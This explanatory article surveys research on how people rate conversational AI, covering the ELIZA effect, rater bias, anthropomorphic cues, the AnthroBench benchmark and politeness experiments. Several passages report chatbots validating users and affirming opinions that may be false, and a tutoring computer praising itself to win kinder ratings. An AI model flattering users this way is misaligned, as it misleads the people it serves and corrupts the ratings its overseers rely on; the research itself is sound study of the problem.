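# How reliably people judge human-like AI, and how human-like features bias their ratings of conversational systems

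## What does it mean to judge a conversational system, and what can go wrong?

A conversational system is a program that exchanges messages or speech with people. Today it is usually a chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, that runs on a large language model. This is a statistical model that learns from vast amounts of human writing to predict the next word. People use these systems to answer questions, write code, draft letters and pass the time, and much of what the systems produce can't be checked against an answer key. A computer can check a sum, but developers mostly rely on people to judge whether a letter of condolence has the right tone or whether an explanation of mortgages would help a first-time buyer.

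Researchers recruit the people who give these judgements, called raters, for studies such as a comparison of two health chatbot designs. Public leaderboards rank systems by votes from site visitors. Developers also pay raters to compare answers and then train models on their choices, so the raters' biases can end up in the next model's answers.

Raters may score a system's answers, say from 1 to 10. Scores are easy to average, but people use scales differently, so one rater's 7 may mean the same as another's 5. Asking raters to choose between two answers avoids this problem, but their choice doesn't show whether both answers were bad. In a blind comparison, raters don't know which system produced which answer. This keeps a company's reputation from swaying their choice, but they still see features of the answers themselves, such as tone and length. Some studies instead ask people to guess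 whether their conversation partner is a human or a machine, as in the imitation game, or Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950.

### Anthropomorphism and human-like cues

Unlike most things people rate, conversational systems have features that people otherwise find only in each other. Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits, such as feelings, intentions or understanding, to something that is not human. A human-like cue is a feature, such as a face, a voice, a name or the word "I", that prompts people to respond to a thing as they would to a person.

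Some authors use the word "anthropomorphism" for both a system's human-like features and people's perception of it as human-like. *Humanizing Machines* (2025) defines it as something designers and users produce together, with designers building in cues and users projecting onto them. *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (2026) also covers both people's perceptions and the system's behaviour. When studying ratings, it is better to separate the two because one can occur without the other. An experimenter can count how often a chatbot produces the words "I feel", but must question or observe users to find out whether they think it has feelings. Many people may thank a chatbot without believing it has a mind.

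Designers add some human-like cues on purpose. *All Too Human?* (Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues, 2024) lists names, voices, chat windows, emoji and the "typing" icon of private messaging. Other cues are a by-product of training, because the model learns from text in which people describe their own lives and then produces similar sentences. *Not What, But How* (2026) sorts the cues in chatbot text into nine types, including references to a personal history, wishes, displays of emotion, empathy, and affirmation of the user's opinions. An affirmation such as "You're right to be worried" is friendly, but it also makes a claim that may be false.

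An evaluator also can't avoid the problem by testing a chatbot with no cues. Akbulut and colleagues count natural language itself as a cue, and Abercrombie, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2023), in *Mirages. On Anthropomorphism in Dialogue Systems*, accept that some degree of anthropomorphism is inevitable. Experiments can therefore only compare more human-like versions with less human-like ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also includes triggers outside the system, such as the setting in which people meet it and the language they use to describe it, so the instructions to raters can act as a trigger too.

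### ELIZA

People responded this way to computers long before language models existed. In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, usually considered the world's first chatbot. In *ELIZA Reanimated*, Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025) describe finding an original printout of the program in his archives and getting it running again.

*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a simple method. The program scanned the user's typed sentence for keywords and picked the one with the highest rank. It used a template attached to that keyword to split the sentence into pieces, then a second rule to combine some of the pieces with a stock phrase. Given "It seems that you hate me", the program matched "you" and "me", discarded the opening, kept "hate" and printed "What makes you think I hate you". It could answer a sentence containing "I am" with "How long have you been" followed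 by the user's next words, regardless of their meaning. When it found no keyword, it printed a filler such as "Please go on" or returned to an earlier remark it had stored. The largest dictionary Weizenbaum had tried held about 50 keywords.

The keywords and rules together formed a script. The famous one, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist in the style of Carl Rogers, who encouraged patients to keep talking. Weizenbaum chose therapy because a therapist can appear to know almost nothing without seeming odd. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose. Most of ELIZA's apparent understanding came from users making this kind of assumption.

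Weizenbaum reported in 1966 that some users were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, though he did not say how many. A year later, in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) wrote about his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew it was a machine. She asked to try it, typed a few sentences, and then said to him, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?" He took this as evidence of how well the program maintained an illusion of understanding. He used stronger language in his 1976 book, writing that short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people" (quoted in Berry and Ciston, 2024). Later writers called the tendency to read understanding into a program's words the ELIZA effect.

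The story is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Someone typing about private matters may want her employer out of the room whatever she believes about the program. Ordinary users were also told to imagine a problem of their own and pretend they were talking to a psychiatrist, and Weizenbaum noted that the replies deteriorated quickly when someone left that role. Even the sample conversation he printed shows signs of tidying before publication, according to Berry and Ciston, who compared versions from 1965 to 1976. For example, the user hopes to get along with her mother in the printed version, but an archive copy has "father" instead. Weizenbaum called the continuity of the dialogue illusory except in the program's last reply, where the user types only "Bullies", which matches no keyword, and the program falls back on a stored remark about her boyfriend.

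Researchers also disagree about what ELIZA's users were doing. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel worked with ELIZA in 1967 and 1968 but never published the results. In *Machine Down*, Eisenmann, Mlynář and colleagues (2023) draw on his papers to argue that users, rather than being deluded, assumed ELIZA was competent and worked to make sense of its odd replies before giving up on them, as people do in any conversation. The extra work left them more invested in the exchange. In earlier experiments, Garfinkel had found that participants were often more satisfied with random yes-or-no answers than with non-random ones. If he was right, a user's satisfaction is weak evidence that an answer is good, even when the user has no mistaken beliefs about machines.

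Weizenbaum had listed experiments that might have settled some of this. An experimenter could make the program's replies worse step by step and see when users stopped believing they were talking to a person, or could vary what users were told beforehand about who was typing. Weizenbaum never ran these experiments, but Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argues that he built the program for this kind of research and never meant it to be a chatbot. Researchers still use ELIZA, mostly as a weak baseline in modern versions of the imitation game.

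### Agreement, validity and telling machine from human

Weizenbaum wrote in 1966 that the crucial test of understanding is whether someone can draw valid conclusions from what he hears, not whether he can continue the conversation. Evaluators still need this distinction. ELIZA could continue a conversation, and users who judged its understanding by that ability may all have agreed, but their agreement would not have shown that it understood them.

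Agreement is how consistently different raters, or the same rater on two occasions, give the same judgement. Validity is how well a judgement tracks the quality the evaluator wants to measure, such as correctness or usefulness. Raters' ability to tell a machine's words from a person's is separate from both. Reports on chatbots often confuse these, for example by treating high ratings from a crowd as proof that the answers were right, or success in an imitation game as a measure of quality.

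In an invented example, several panels score answers to the question "What is the capital of Australia?" Some answers come from people and some from a chatbot, and the raters also guess which are which.

- On one panel every rater gives 9 out of 10 to a cheerful answer that names Sydney and 5 to a curt one that names Canberra, which is correct. Their guesses about the authors are no better than coin tosses. They agree perfectly and have nothing else to recommend them.
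- On another panel the marks for Canberra run from 3 to 10 and the marks for Sydney from 1 to 8. Two raters seldom match, and they too guess the authors at chance, but the panel's average puts the right answer on top.
- A last panel spots the chatbot every time, because its replies arrive within two seconds. The marks scatter, and the averages bear no relation to which city is the capital.

A panel's ratings can be scattered and still have the right average, but any single rater on that panel would be a poor guide. Evaluators who plan to rely on one rater per answer therefore need raters who agree, even though agreement alone is not enough to make the ratings valid.

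Agreement between raters is also much easier to measure than validity, because it requires only two sets of ratings. Measuring validity requires an outside standard, such as an answer key or a later check of whether the advice worked, and evaluators use raters mostly when they don't have one.

### Random and systematic error

Raters make two kinds of error. Random error varies from one rater to the next, because one is tired, another is generous, and another misreads the question. It pushes scores up as often as down, so averaging over more raters reduces it. Systematic error pushes scores in one direction and remains in the average however many people take part.

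Suppose two systems are rated on a ten-point scale, and system A has a true quality of 6.0 and system B of 6.3. System A also has a friendly manner that adds 0.5 to its ratings. On average, raters will give A 6.5 and B 6.3, putting the worse system ahead by 0.2 points. Individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2, so a typical rating is about two points away from the average.

How clearly the gap between the two average ratings shows up depends on its standard error, the typical amount by which chance moves it. With *n* separate raters for each system, the standard error is 2 × √(2/*n*).

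| Raters per system | Standard error of the gap | Expected gap (0.2) in standard errors | Chance that A comes out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.28 | 0.7 | about 76% |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 2.2 | about 99% |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 7.1 | practically certain |

With 100 raters per system, A usually wins, but B comes out ahead about one time in four, so a careful analyst would not name a winner. With 10,000, A's incorrect lead is about seven standard errors, far more than the two or so that researchers commonly require. The extra raters reduce random error but not the bias from A's friendly manner, so the wrong result looks more certain. Without the friendly manner, the extra raters would have been useful, because B would win about 86% of the time with 100 raters and almost always with 10,000.

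The ratings alone would not reveal the error, because they would look the same if A really were a 6.5. Measures of agreement would not help either, since a bonus that every rater gives to A does not make the raters disagree. To detect the extra half point, the evaluator needs evidence beyond these ratings, such as a count of factual mistakes, or a second version of A with the same content and a plainer manner.

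Whether the half point is an error depends on what the evaluator wanted to know. A pleasant manner can be part of quality. Someone who has just lost a job and asks a chatbot what to do next may get more out of a kind answer than a brusque one, if only because they read it to the end. If the aim was to learn which system people would rather talk to every day, A's friendliness should count towards its score, and A should rank first. Manner becomes a bias only when it changes a judgement of something else, as when a rater marking correctness gives a false answer a higher mark because it was kind.

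Many evaluations don't separate an answer's manner from its content. Raters pick the better answer and decide for themselves how much manner should count. Their votes therefore don't show whether they simply enjoyed the tone or took it as a sign that the facts were right.

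## Which features make people treat an object as a person?

People respond to cues much simpler than a friendly manner, which requires language and some sign of attention to the other person. Psychologists have shown this with cardboard shapes, dolls and pictures of robots. Their experiments help explain why a chatbot can prompt the same response with text alone.

### Moving shapes

Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed students a film about two and a half minutes long. A large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moved in and around a rectangle, part of which opened and closed like a door. The experimenters gave 34 women one instruction, to write down what happened. One described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, though she once called the large triangle "he". The other 33 wrote about living things, usually people (two saw birds),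 and 19 told a connected story. In a typical story, a man has arranged to meet a girl, she arrives with another man, and the two men fight.

The viewers also agreed on details. A second group of 36 was told to treat the shapes as people and answer questions about them. All but one called the large triangle aggressive, mean or something similar, and half thought the triangles were two men fighting over a woman. Heider and Simmel traced this agreement to timing and contact. The large triangle hits the small one more often than it is hit and drives it backwards, so it looks like the winner. When another 44 women saw the film in reverse, their stories varied much more. All but two still described human actions, though the questions they were asked used the word "person".

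*Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* describes a test with 32 new videos and 66 participants, who again attributed intentions and emotions to the shapes without prompting. The test adds to the evidence from a single film with a chase and a fight, which can't show how people see movement in general. How much participants did this varied by viewer and by video. Parovel (2023), in *Perceiving animacy from kinematics*, reviews many such experiments and describes the impression of life as fast, automatic and irresistible.

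Heider and Simmel used words such as "fight" and "chases" in their own summary of the film because a purely geometrical description would have been too complicated. Some of their participants may have chosen the same words for the same reason, so the participants' descriptions don't show that they believed a triangle could be angry.

### Faces and eyes

People are much stricter when an experimenter asks them directly whether something is alive. Looser and Wheatley (2010), in *The Tipping Point of Animacy*, paired 20 faces of dolls and statues with photographs of similar-looking people, then used software to blend each pair in even steps. Sixty students rated 220 of the blends on a scale from "definitely alive" to "definitely not alive". Ratings changed from "not alive" to "alive" at 64% human photograph, above the 50% expected if they had followed the share of human photograph in the image.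 When the students scrolled through each series to find where life began, they chose an image that was 67% human on average. The less realistic the doll, the more human photograph the blend needed to seem alive.

Two months later, 25 of the students rated the same images on whether the face could make a plan, could feel pain and had a mind. The tipping points for these three ratings did not differ significantly from the one for life.

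The change at that point is also fairly sudden. Another 25 people saw two images in quick succession and said whether they were the same or different. The differing pairs were always 18 percentage points apart on the scale from doll to human, but people told them apart more easily when the change took a face from lifeless to alive. Looser and Wheatley calculated sensitivity (d′), a measure of how well people distinguish the images regardless of any general tendency to answer "same" or "different". Sensitivity was 0.78 for pairs that straddled the tipping point and between 0.27 and 0.46 for other pairs.

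To find out which part of the face mattered most, the researchers showed 27 people cropped images of a single eye, mouth, nose or patch of skin. Ratings of the eye alone accounted for 75.3% of the variation in ratings of the whole face, and the mouth added another 5.2%. The second figure understates the mouth's importance because the analysis entered the eye first and counted only the variation that the eye had not already explained. On its own, the mouth would have accounted for about two-thirds of the variation. No single feature, including the eye, scored above 68% on the scale of aliveness, even when it came from an unaltered photograph of a person.

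Eyes also affect how people judge robots' minds. Jari Hietanen and two colleagues used an image generator to make 48 pictures of humanoid robots and prepared each robot in two versions, one with eyes and one without. *The presence of robot eyes affects perception of mind* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 200 people rated the robots' agency and experience on a scale from one to nine. Tampere University's *Eyes affect our perception of a humanoid robot's mind* (2025) defines agency as abilities such as thinking and self-control, and experience as the capacity to feel emotions. Robots with eyes scored higher on both, and the difference was larger for child-like robots.

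Another 100 people took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly someone pairs pictures with words. If people sort faster when robots with eyes share a response key with "emotional" than when eyeless robots do, they associate eyes with emotion. The words concerned agency for 51 participants and experience for the other 49. Both groups associated eyes with having more of a mind. Hietanen concluded that eyes affect people at an early, preconscious stage.

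That may be right, but a fast association doesn't show what people believe about robots. People spend their lives reading feelings in human eyes, so they would probably link eyes with emotion whatever they thought about robots. The comparison also can't show whether having eyes strengthened the association or a gap where the eyes should be weakened it. The participants, all from Western English-speaking countries, saw only still images, so real robots that move and speak might produce a different result.

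### The uncanny valley

Human-like features may also put people off. In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people's affinity for robots rises as the robots become more human-like, drops sharply when they look almost human, and rises again once they look fully human. In *The Uncanny Valley*, IEEE Spectrum's English translation, he calls this drop the uncanny valley and expects it to be deeper for things that move.

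Most tests have found something like the uncanny valley. In *A meta-analysis of the uncanny valley's independent and dependent variables*, Diel, Weigelt and Macdorman (2022) combined 72 of the 468 studies they screened. They found a significant effect but noted that researchers still disagree about its cause and how to measure it. *Understanding the Uncanny* reports a clear valley in 72 people's reactions to pictures of 60 robots and humans. In *Neural correlates of the uncanny valley effect for robots and hyper-realistic masks*, ratings of liking, friendliness and calm dipped for android faces. Mara, Appel and Gnambs, however, called earlier findings inconclusive and pooled 131 evaluations of robots by 3,556 people. Later researchers cite their analysis for a simpler pattern, in which human-like characteristics generally make machines more likeable.

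Looser and Wheatley's results for blended faces are also evidence against an uncanny valley. Pleasantness ratings rose in a nearly straight line from doll to human, with no dip near the tipping point, though a few participants remarked that some images were creepy. *Persistence of the uncanny valley* cites this result and a similar one from another laboratory as contrary evidence.

The way the researchers made the images may explain the disagreement. In a smooth blend, the eyes, skin and mouth become more human at the same rate, while an android may have lifelike skin and glassy eyes. MacDorman and Chattopadhyay (2016), in *Reducing consistency in human realism increases the uncanny valley effect*, found that such mismatches made the effect stronger, whereas uncertainty about whether something was human did not. Lunardini, Geminiani and Antonietti (2020), in *Uncanny but not confusing*, also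 argue against confusion as the cause. Using 182 images of real robot and human faces, they found that the valley did not fall at the boundary between "robot" and "human". *Understanding the Uncanny*, however, reports that ambiguous appearance and odd features both provoke aversion.

Almost all of this research concerns looks, so it is a poor guide to text. Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues came closer in *The Uncanny of Mind in a Machine*, which used only written descriptions of a new generation of robots. Readers found the robots eeriest when they were described as able to feel, less eerie when they could plan and control themselves, and least eerie when they were mere tools. A chatbot that claims to have feelings might therefore unsettle some users, though it might charm others.

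### Two explanations

In 2007 the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed a three-factor theory of when people anthropomorphise. People know more about people than about almost anything else, so they draw on that knowledge to explain unfamiliar things, especially things that resemble a person. They also want to predict and control what happens around them, a motive psychologists call effectance, and treating an object as if it had intentions can help them do so. Finally, they want company, and an object can supply some of it when other people don't. Harris, van Etten and Gimenez-Fernandez (2020), in *Exploring how harming and helping behaviors drive prediction and explanation during anthropomorphism*, list the factors as three motives: explanation, effectance and belonging.

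Clifford Nass, who spent much of his career studying how people behave towards computers, offered an evolutionary account. Other people were the source of most opportunities and dangers for early humans, he argued, so it paid to treat anything that might be human-like as human-like, even when the chance was low. He listed eight likely triggers:

- use of language
- a voice, including a synthetic one
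- a face, including a dog-like one
- displays of emotion
- interactivity, especially when replies depend on what came before
- attention to the user
- autonomy or unpredictability
- a role that people usually fill, such as teacher or telephone operator

He expected things with more of these triggers to produce stronger social responses, across a wider range of behaviour.

Both accounts predict that an unpredictable machine will seem more like a person. Nass treats unpredictability as a cue in itself. In the three-factor theory, it matters because the user wants to know what the machine will do next, so a user with nothing at stake should respond to it less.

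The theories differ more clearly over who responds. The three-factor theory predicts that a lonely person will anthropomorphise a chatbot more than someone with plenty of company, even if the chatbot sends both the same words. Nass's list contains nothing about the user. It predicts that extra cues, such as a voice or a job title, will strengthen the response even in people who know how the machine works, which is why he chose expert computer users for his experiments on politeness.

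If loneliness or a need for control leads raters to treat a chatbot as a person, the bias in their scores will depend on who they are, and a different panel may give a different result. If the chatbot's human-like cues alone cause this, recruiting other raters will not help much, and the evaluator has to change the cues. The experiments give some support to both views. Viewers differed in how much they read into moving shapes, and in the implicit association test the absence of eyes weakened the link with emotion most among people keen on new technology. But nearly everyone who watched Heider and Simmel's film saw living things.

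The blended faces are a problem for Nass's rule. A face that is 60% human is surely human-like enough to satisfy the rule, yet most people did not judge such faces to be alive. The rule can still hold if it describes how people react to a thing and not what they conclude about it. Its evolutionary part is harder to test, because people could learn the same habits from a lifetime of conversation.

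### Cues in text

A text-only chatbot has no face, but it uses language, replies to what the user just typed and often fills a human role such as tutor or adviser. Language may be a particularly strong cue. Reinecke's *Humanizing Chatbots Is Hard To Resist* cites experiments in which infants too young to talk treated communication as a sign of agency, often more readily than they did physical resemblance to a typical agent.

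A chatbot's text can add further cues. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) collects 14 of them from earlier research and sorts them into four categories. The examples in this table are invented.

| Category | What it includes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Personhood | First-person pronouns, a personal history, family or friends | "I was a shy child." |
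| Physical embodiment | Claims to have a body or to move about | "I went for a walk this morning." |
| Internal states | Claims of emotions, wishes or intentions | "I was worried about you." |
| Relationship-building | Empathy, validation, claims to have had similar troubles | "That sounds exhausting, and you're right to be annoyed." |

How often a system says "I" can be a misleading measure of how human-like it sounds, even though a computer can count the word without error. In *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments*, Ayad and Mitra (2026) prompted a language model to produce 690 simulated requests for a verdict on an everyday quarrel, such as whether the user had been wrong to offend a relative, and sent them to four models. Gemini 2.5 Flash used first-person pronouns in 83.62% of its responses and GPT 4.1 Mini in 11.88%. Yet GPT 4.1 Mini scored highest of the four on warmth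 and human-like style, with sentences such as "Your feelings are completely valid", and Gemini scored lowest. Ayad and Mitra acknowledge that the style measure equates a human style with a warm one, so a rude human would score badly.

Labelling other cues requires a judgement about meaning. *Not What, But How* used a language model to label them, then asked two people to check 150 responses. The checkers accepted at least 99% of the labels for personal history, but only 83% and 87% of those for validation. Part of that gap may arise because personal histories are rare, so a labeller that nearly always answers "absent" will nearly always be right. Validation is also harder to define, since "You're right" may be flattery or just a correct answer to a question.

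### AnthroBench

Ibrahim and colleagues turned their list into a benchmark, AnthroBench, which counts these behaviours over a whole conversation. They began with 120 questions likely to draw out the behaviours, such as "What was your favourite thing to do as a child?" A language model rewrote each question to fit eight scenarios, producing 960 opening messages. The scenarios covered friendship, life coaching, career development and general planning, with two for each.

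In each test conversation, another language model plays the user, sending the first message and continuing until the chatbot has replied five times. Each chatbot produces 4,800 messages in total. Three language models then act as judges in place of people, labelling every message for 13 of the behaviours. Each judge labels a message three times, and its most frequent answer is used. AnthroBench counts a behaviour as present if at least two of the three judges find it. For first-person pronouns, it uses a simple word count instead.

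The researchers tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, four chatbots from 2024 that newer models have since replaced. All four showed similar patterns of human-like behaviour. Validation and first-person pronouns each appeared in more than half of each chatbot's messages, while claims to have a body were much rarer. Conversations about friendship and life coaching contained the most human-like behaviour.

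For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of first appearances came in the second to fifth reply, so a rater who sees only one question and answer would miss them. When a message contained one of these behaviours, the next message was more likely to contain them too. The topic may partly explain this, since a conversation about loneliness gives a chatbot a reason to express sympathy in every reply. The opening messages were meant to provoke the behaviours, so the percentages don't estimate how often they occur in everyday use.

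A count of human-like behaviours is useful only if people notice them. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning 1,101 adults to one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, one instructed to show many of the behaviours and the other to show few. After chatting for 10 to 20 minutes, participants answered four questions about how human-like the chatbot was. The average score was 4 out of 5 for the version with many behaviours and 3.25 for the other. A randomly chosen participant from the first group would give a higher score than one from the second about 71% of the time, counting ties as half.

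Participants also described the chatbot in a short paragraph. For each mention of the chatbot, a program called AnthroScore estimated how likely a human pronoun such as "she" was to fit, compared with a non-human one such as "it". At the median, the human pronoun was four times as likely as the non-human one for the version with many behaviours, and three times as likely for the other version.

This is good evidence that the 14 behaviours together affect how people see a chatbot. It doesn't show which of them matter, because the instructions changed them all at once and may have changed the general tone too. It also doesn't show that AnthroBench can detect the smaller differences between commercial chatbots, because the experiment compared two deliberately extreme versions of one model. Even the plainer version, with most of the cues removed, scored above the middle of the scale, so removing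 them did not make the chatbot seem like a machine.

### Social responses and stated beliefs

A participant who gives a chatbot 4 out of 5 for human-likeness may only mean that it writes like a person. People can call a triangle a bully or be polite to a computer without believing that the object has a mind, because these are automatic social responses. Nass's participants denied being polite to the computer. Evaluators who want to exclude susceptible raters therefore can't find them by asking whether they think chatbots have feelings.

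When researchers do ask about minds, most people attribute very little mind to AI. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025), 975 Americans rated a selection from 14 AI systems and 12 other things, including a rock, an ant and an adult human. They scored each from 0 to 100 on abilities such as feeling pain and working towards a goal. They rated ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as the rock. Jennie, a robot dog, scored highest for feeling among the AI systems, but still far below the ant.

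The systems scored higher on agency. Participants rated all of them above inanimate objects, and rated Cicero, Meta's program for playing the board game Diplomacy, about level with a chicken. They gave still higher ratings for moral responsibility, holding a self-driving Tesla about as responsible for harm as a chimpanzee. People can evidently think a machine plans, and even blame it, without thinking it feels anything.

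Other surveys seem to contradict this. Reinecke cites one in which 67% of participants attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT, while Ladak and colleagues cite a nationally representative US survey in which 10% believed it was sentient. Much of the difference probably comes from the questions. The 67% includes people who thought ChatGPT might be conscious to a very small degree, while the 10% includes only people who agreed that it was sentient, which the survey defined as being able to have positive and negative experiences. The average rating can also be close to a rock's even if a minority of people give much higher scores.

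Contact with a system also changes how much of a mind people attribute to it. Ladak and colleagues describe an experiment in which people attributed more agency and experience to ChatGPT after reading its responses to three short prompts. Their own participants saw only a picture and a two-sentence description of each system, so raters who have just talked to a chatbot for 20 minutes may well attribute more of a mind to it than these surveys suggest.

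## Do people rate a machine more kindly when it is the one asking?

A chatbot that has just helped someone can also ask how helpful it was. When a person asks others to rate their work, the answers tend to be flattering. Reeves and Nass (1996) gave the example that if one of them phoned a reader to ask about their book, the reader would probably say it was fine, but a stranger making the same call might hear something less positive. Reeves and Nass argued that people are polite to computers in the same way.

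The argument is part of a wider theory, usually called "computers are social actors" (CASA). It holds that people automatically apply the social rules they learned with other people to machines that give similar cues. Nass and Moon counted politeness and reciprocity among these overlearned habits. They rejected anthropomorphism, which they took to mean a conscious belief, as an explanation. Reeves and Nass also claimed that age, knowledge and experience make no difference.

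### The politeness experiment

The best-known evidence for the theory is an experiment that Nass's team published in 1994 and Nass and two colleagues reported more fully in 1999. The team recruited 30 Stanford undergraduates who all used computers daily.

Each student began with a tutoring session. A computer displayed 20 facts about American culture, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date, and the student marked how much they already knew about each. The instructions said that the computer chose the facts from a pool of 1,000 to suit the student, but everyone saw the same 20 in the same order. The students then took a 12-question multiple-choice test, which had no correct answers, though they believed it did. Afterwards, the computer went through the test, marked the same eight questions correct for every student, and praised its own teaching. After one "correct" answer,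 it said that it had provided very useful facts and had "performed extremely well".

Finally, the students rated the computer on 21 adjectives. Twelve, such as "helpful", "knowledgeable" and "warm", described the tutoring, and nine, such as "accurate" and "fair", described the scoring. Ten students answered on the computer that had taught them, ten on an identical computer elsewhere, and ten on paper.

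The self-praise was meant to make clear what a polite answer would be when the tutor asked for students' opinions. Everyone had received the same lesson, test and marks, so the students at the second computer had no reason to think less of the first one's teaching. If they still gave it lower ratings, the most likely reason is that they felt freer to say what they thought. The paper questionnaire is a weaker comparison because people may answer differently on paper than on a screen, whoever is asking. The comparison with the second computer also has a small flaw, because moving to another machine gives people a moment to reconsider.

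The researchers had removed most human-like cues. The computer had no face or voice in the first experiment, called itself "this computer" and never "I", and expressed no emotion. Still, the average rating was 5.6 out of 10 when the same computer asked for it and 4.5 when a different one did. Students who answered on paper were also less positive. A second experiment, with 30 more people and computers that spoke, showed the same pattern.

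Nass's team also predicted that polite ratings would be closer together as well as higher, because honest opinions of a tutor differ from person to person, while people telling a white lie tend to say much the same thing. For each of the 21 adjectives, the team calculated the standard deviation across the people in each condition. The average standard deviation was 2.0 on the same computer and 2.5 on the different one.

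This second result is weaker than it looks. The ratings were not bunched at the top of the scale, so that does not explain the smaller spread. But the calculation treats the 21 adjectives as separate evidence, although the same few people rated all of them. A single student with extreme opinions could have widened the spread of most adjectives at once.

The small number of students is also a problem for the main result. With ten people in each condition, a difference must reach about 0.9 standard deviations to pass the usual test of statistical significance, so any significant difference in an experiment this size will be very large. The observed difference was about 1.6 standard deviations, far more than social psychologists normally find. If the true effect were 0.3 standard deviations, an experiment this size would detect it only about one time in ten, and would then exaggerate it at least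 threefold. The results of two experiments agreed, which makes it less likely that chance produced the whole effect, unless other attempts failed and were not published.

### The replication

Nobody repeated the experiment directly for almost 30 years. In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, Heyselaar (2023) followed the published scripts with 132 people at Radboud University in the Netherlands. She used the same kinds of facts, the same self-praise and the same 21 adjectives, but left out the paper questionnaire. The table compares her results with the original ones.

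| | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| People in the two computer conditions | 20 | 132 |
| Average rating, same computer | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| Average rating, different computer | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| Average spread per adjective, same computer | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Average spread per adjective, different computer | 2.5 | 2.1 |

The difference between her two groups was close to zero, at −0.03 standard deviations. With this many people, plausible values range from about −0.4 to 0.3, which rules out anything near the size of the original effect but not a small effect. If politeness added 0.2 standard deviations to ratings, an experiment of this size would fail to detect it about four times in five.

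Heyselaar concludes that the theory may hold only for new technology. In the early 1990s, even people who used computers daily mostly used them to write documents and email, so a computer that taught them, marked their work and commented on its own performance was a novelty, but by 2022 it no longer was. She supports this with a study in which people talked to a chatbot over three weeks and found it less likeable with each conversation. She also sorts earlier experiments by how new the device was. People responded socially to a talking car navigation system in 2005 and to a lost robot that asked for help in 2016, but not to robots in a 2021 study.

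That sorting is rather loose, since it requires robots to be new in 2016 and familiar five years later. Evidence from when handheld computers were new also counts against it. Goldstein, Alsiö and Werdenhoff (2002), in *The Media Equation Does Not Always Apply*, gave 25 people seven tasks on a handheld computer or smartphone. None of them had used a handheld computer before, so on Heyselaar's account they should have been polite. Instead they listed fewer likes and more dislikes when the device was present. Their performance on the tasks explained their attitudes much better than the device's presence did.

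Heyselaar also suggests that, because people now assume computers share data, her participants may have thought the first computer would learn what they told the second and been polite to both. Her averages fit this idea, since both are close to the original "polite" score of 5.6 and well above 4.5. They would also fit if Dutch students in 2022 liked the tutor more than Stanford students had. The paper questionnaire could have helped distinguish these explanations, since people worried about shared data should be franker on paper.

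The simplest explanation is that the original experiments greatly overestimated the effect, and that people's politeness to a plain desktop computer was always slight. The replication can't show that people changed, because only the recent measurement is reliable. But it does contradict the strong form of the theory, that everyone responds this way regardless of experience.

### Phones, virtual agents and a robot

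Other researchers asked the same question using different devices. Most found less politeness than Nass's team had, and the exceptions don't form a clear pattern.

In *Media Equation Revisited*, 63 people talked for ten minutes to Max, a life-sized virtual man on a screen. Max then asked some of them to evaluate him, while others filled in a paper questionnaire, either facing him or in another room. People rated Max as more competent when he asked than when they wrote their answers in front of him, by 0.66 standard deviations. Ratings of his friendliness, naturalness and activity did not differ significantly. Competence ratings also did not differ significantly between Max's interview and the questionnaire in the other room, where people should have felt freest to criticise him. One significant result among four ratings and several comparisons is weak evidence that people rate a machine more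 kindly when it asks.

Karr-Wisniewski and Prietula (2010) varied both the computer and the website that people used to give their evaluation. Among 72 participants, the computer made no significant difference, but the website changed ratings by about half a standard deviation. That estimate is very uncertain, but the idea behind it is sensible, because people who use an online service probably think they are dealing with the service rather than the computer.

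Carolus and colleagues (2018) tested this with smartphones and 108 people. Participants' ratings of a phone did not differ significantly between those who answered on that phone and those who answered on another one from the laboratory. Participants who answered on their own phones were more critical, by 0.57 standard deviations. The researchers had expected this, reasoning that people feel closer to their own phones and so answer more honestly on them. But holding a familiar phone may simply remind people of what they prefer about it.

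A humanoid robot should elicit more politeness than any of these, since it has a face, a voice and gestures. Researchers at the Bundeswehr University Munich tested one in 2017 and 2018 with 107 students, only five of whom had ever taken part in a robot experiment. Each student talked for about a minute and a half with Pepper, a robot controlled by a hidden operator, about topics such as pets and favourite colours. Then Pepper itself, a different robot called Nao or a tablet computer read out questions about how likeable Pepper was and how well the conversation had gone, and the student answered aloud.

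| Who asked the questions | Likeability of Pepper (out of 5) | Quality of the conversation (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Pepper | 3.05 | 4.16 |
| Nao | 2.78 | 4.13 |
| Tablet | 3.09 | 4.36 |

Pepper's scores when it ran the interview itself did not differ significantly from its scores with any other interviewer. Its likeability score was better when it asked the questions than when Nao did, as the theory predicts, but its scores were at least as favorable when the tablet asked. These results also fit poorly with Heyselaar's interpretation, because a talking robot was new to nearly all of these students.

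The experiment does not rule out a moderate effect. The likeability gap between Pepper and Nao was 0.41 standard deviations, with plausible values from just below zero to 0.88. The researchers had planned for a larger effect than is typical in social psychology, and calculated afterwards that they would have needed about 222 people to detect a typical one. Their students were also mostly young men with a military background. Because the conversation went well, few had a harsh opinion to hide, so a test of white lies would need a machine that does something badly.

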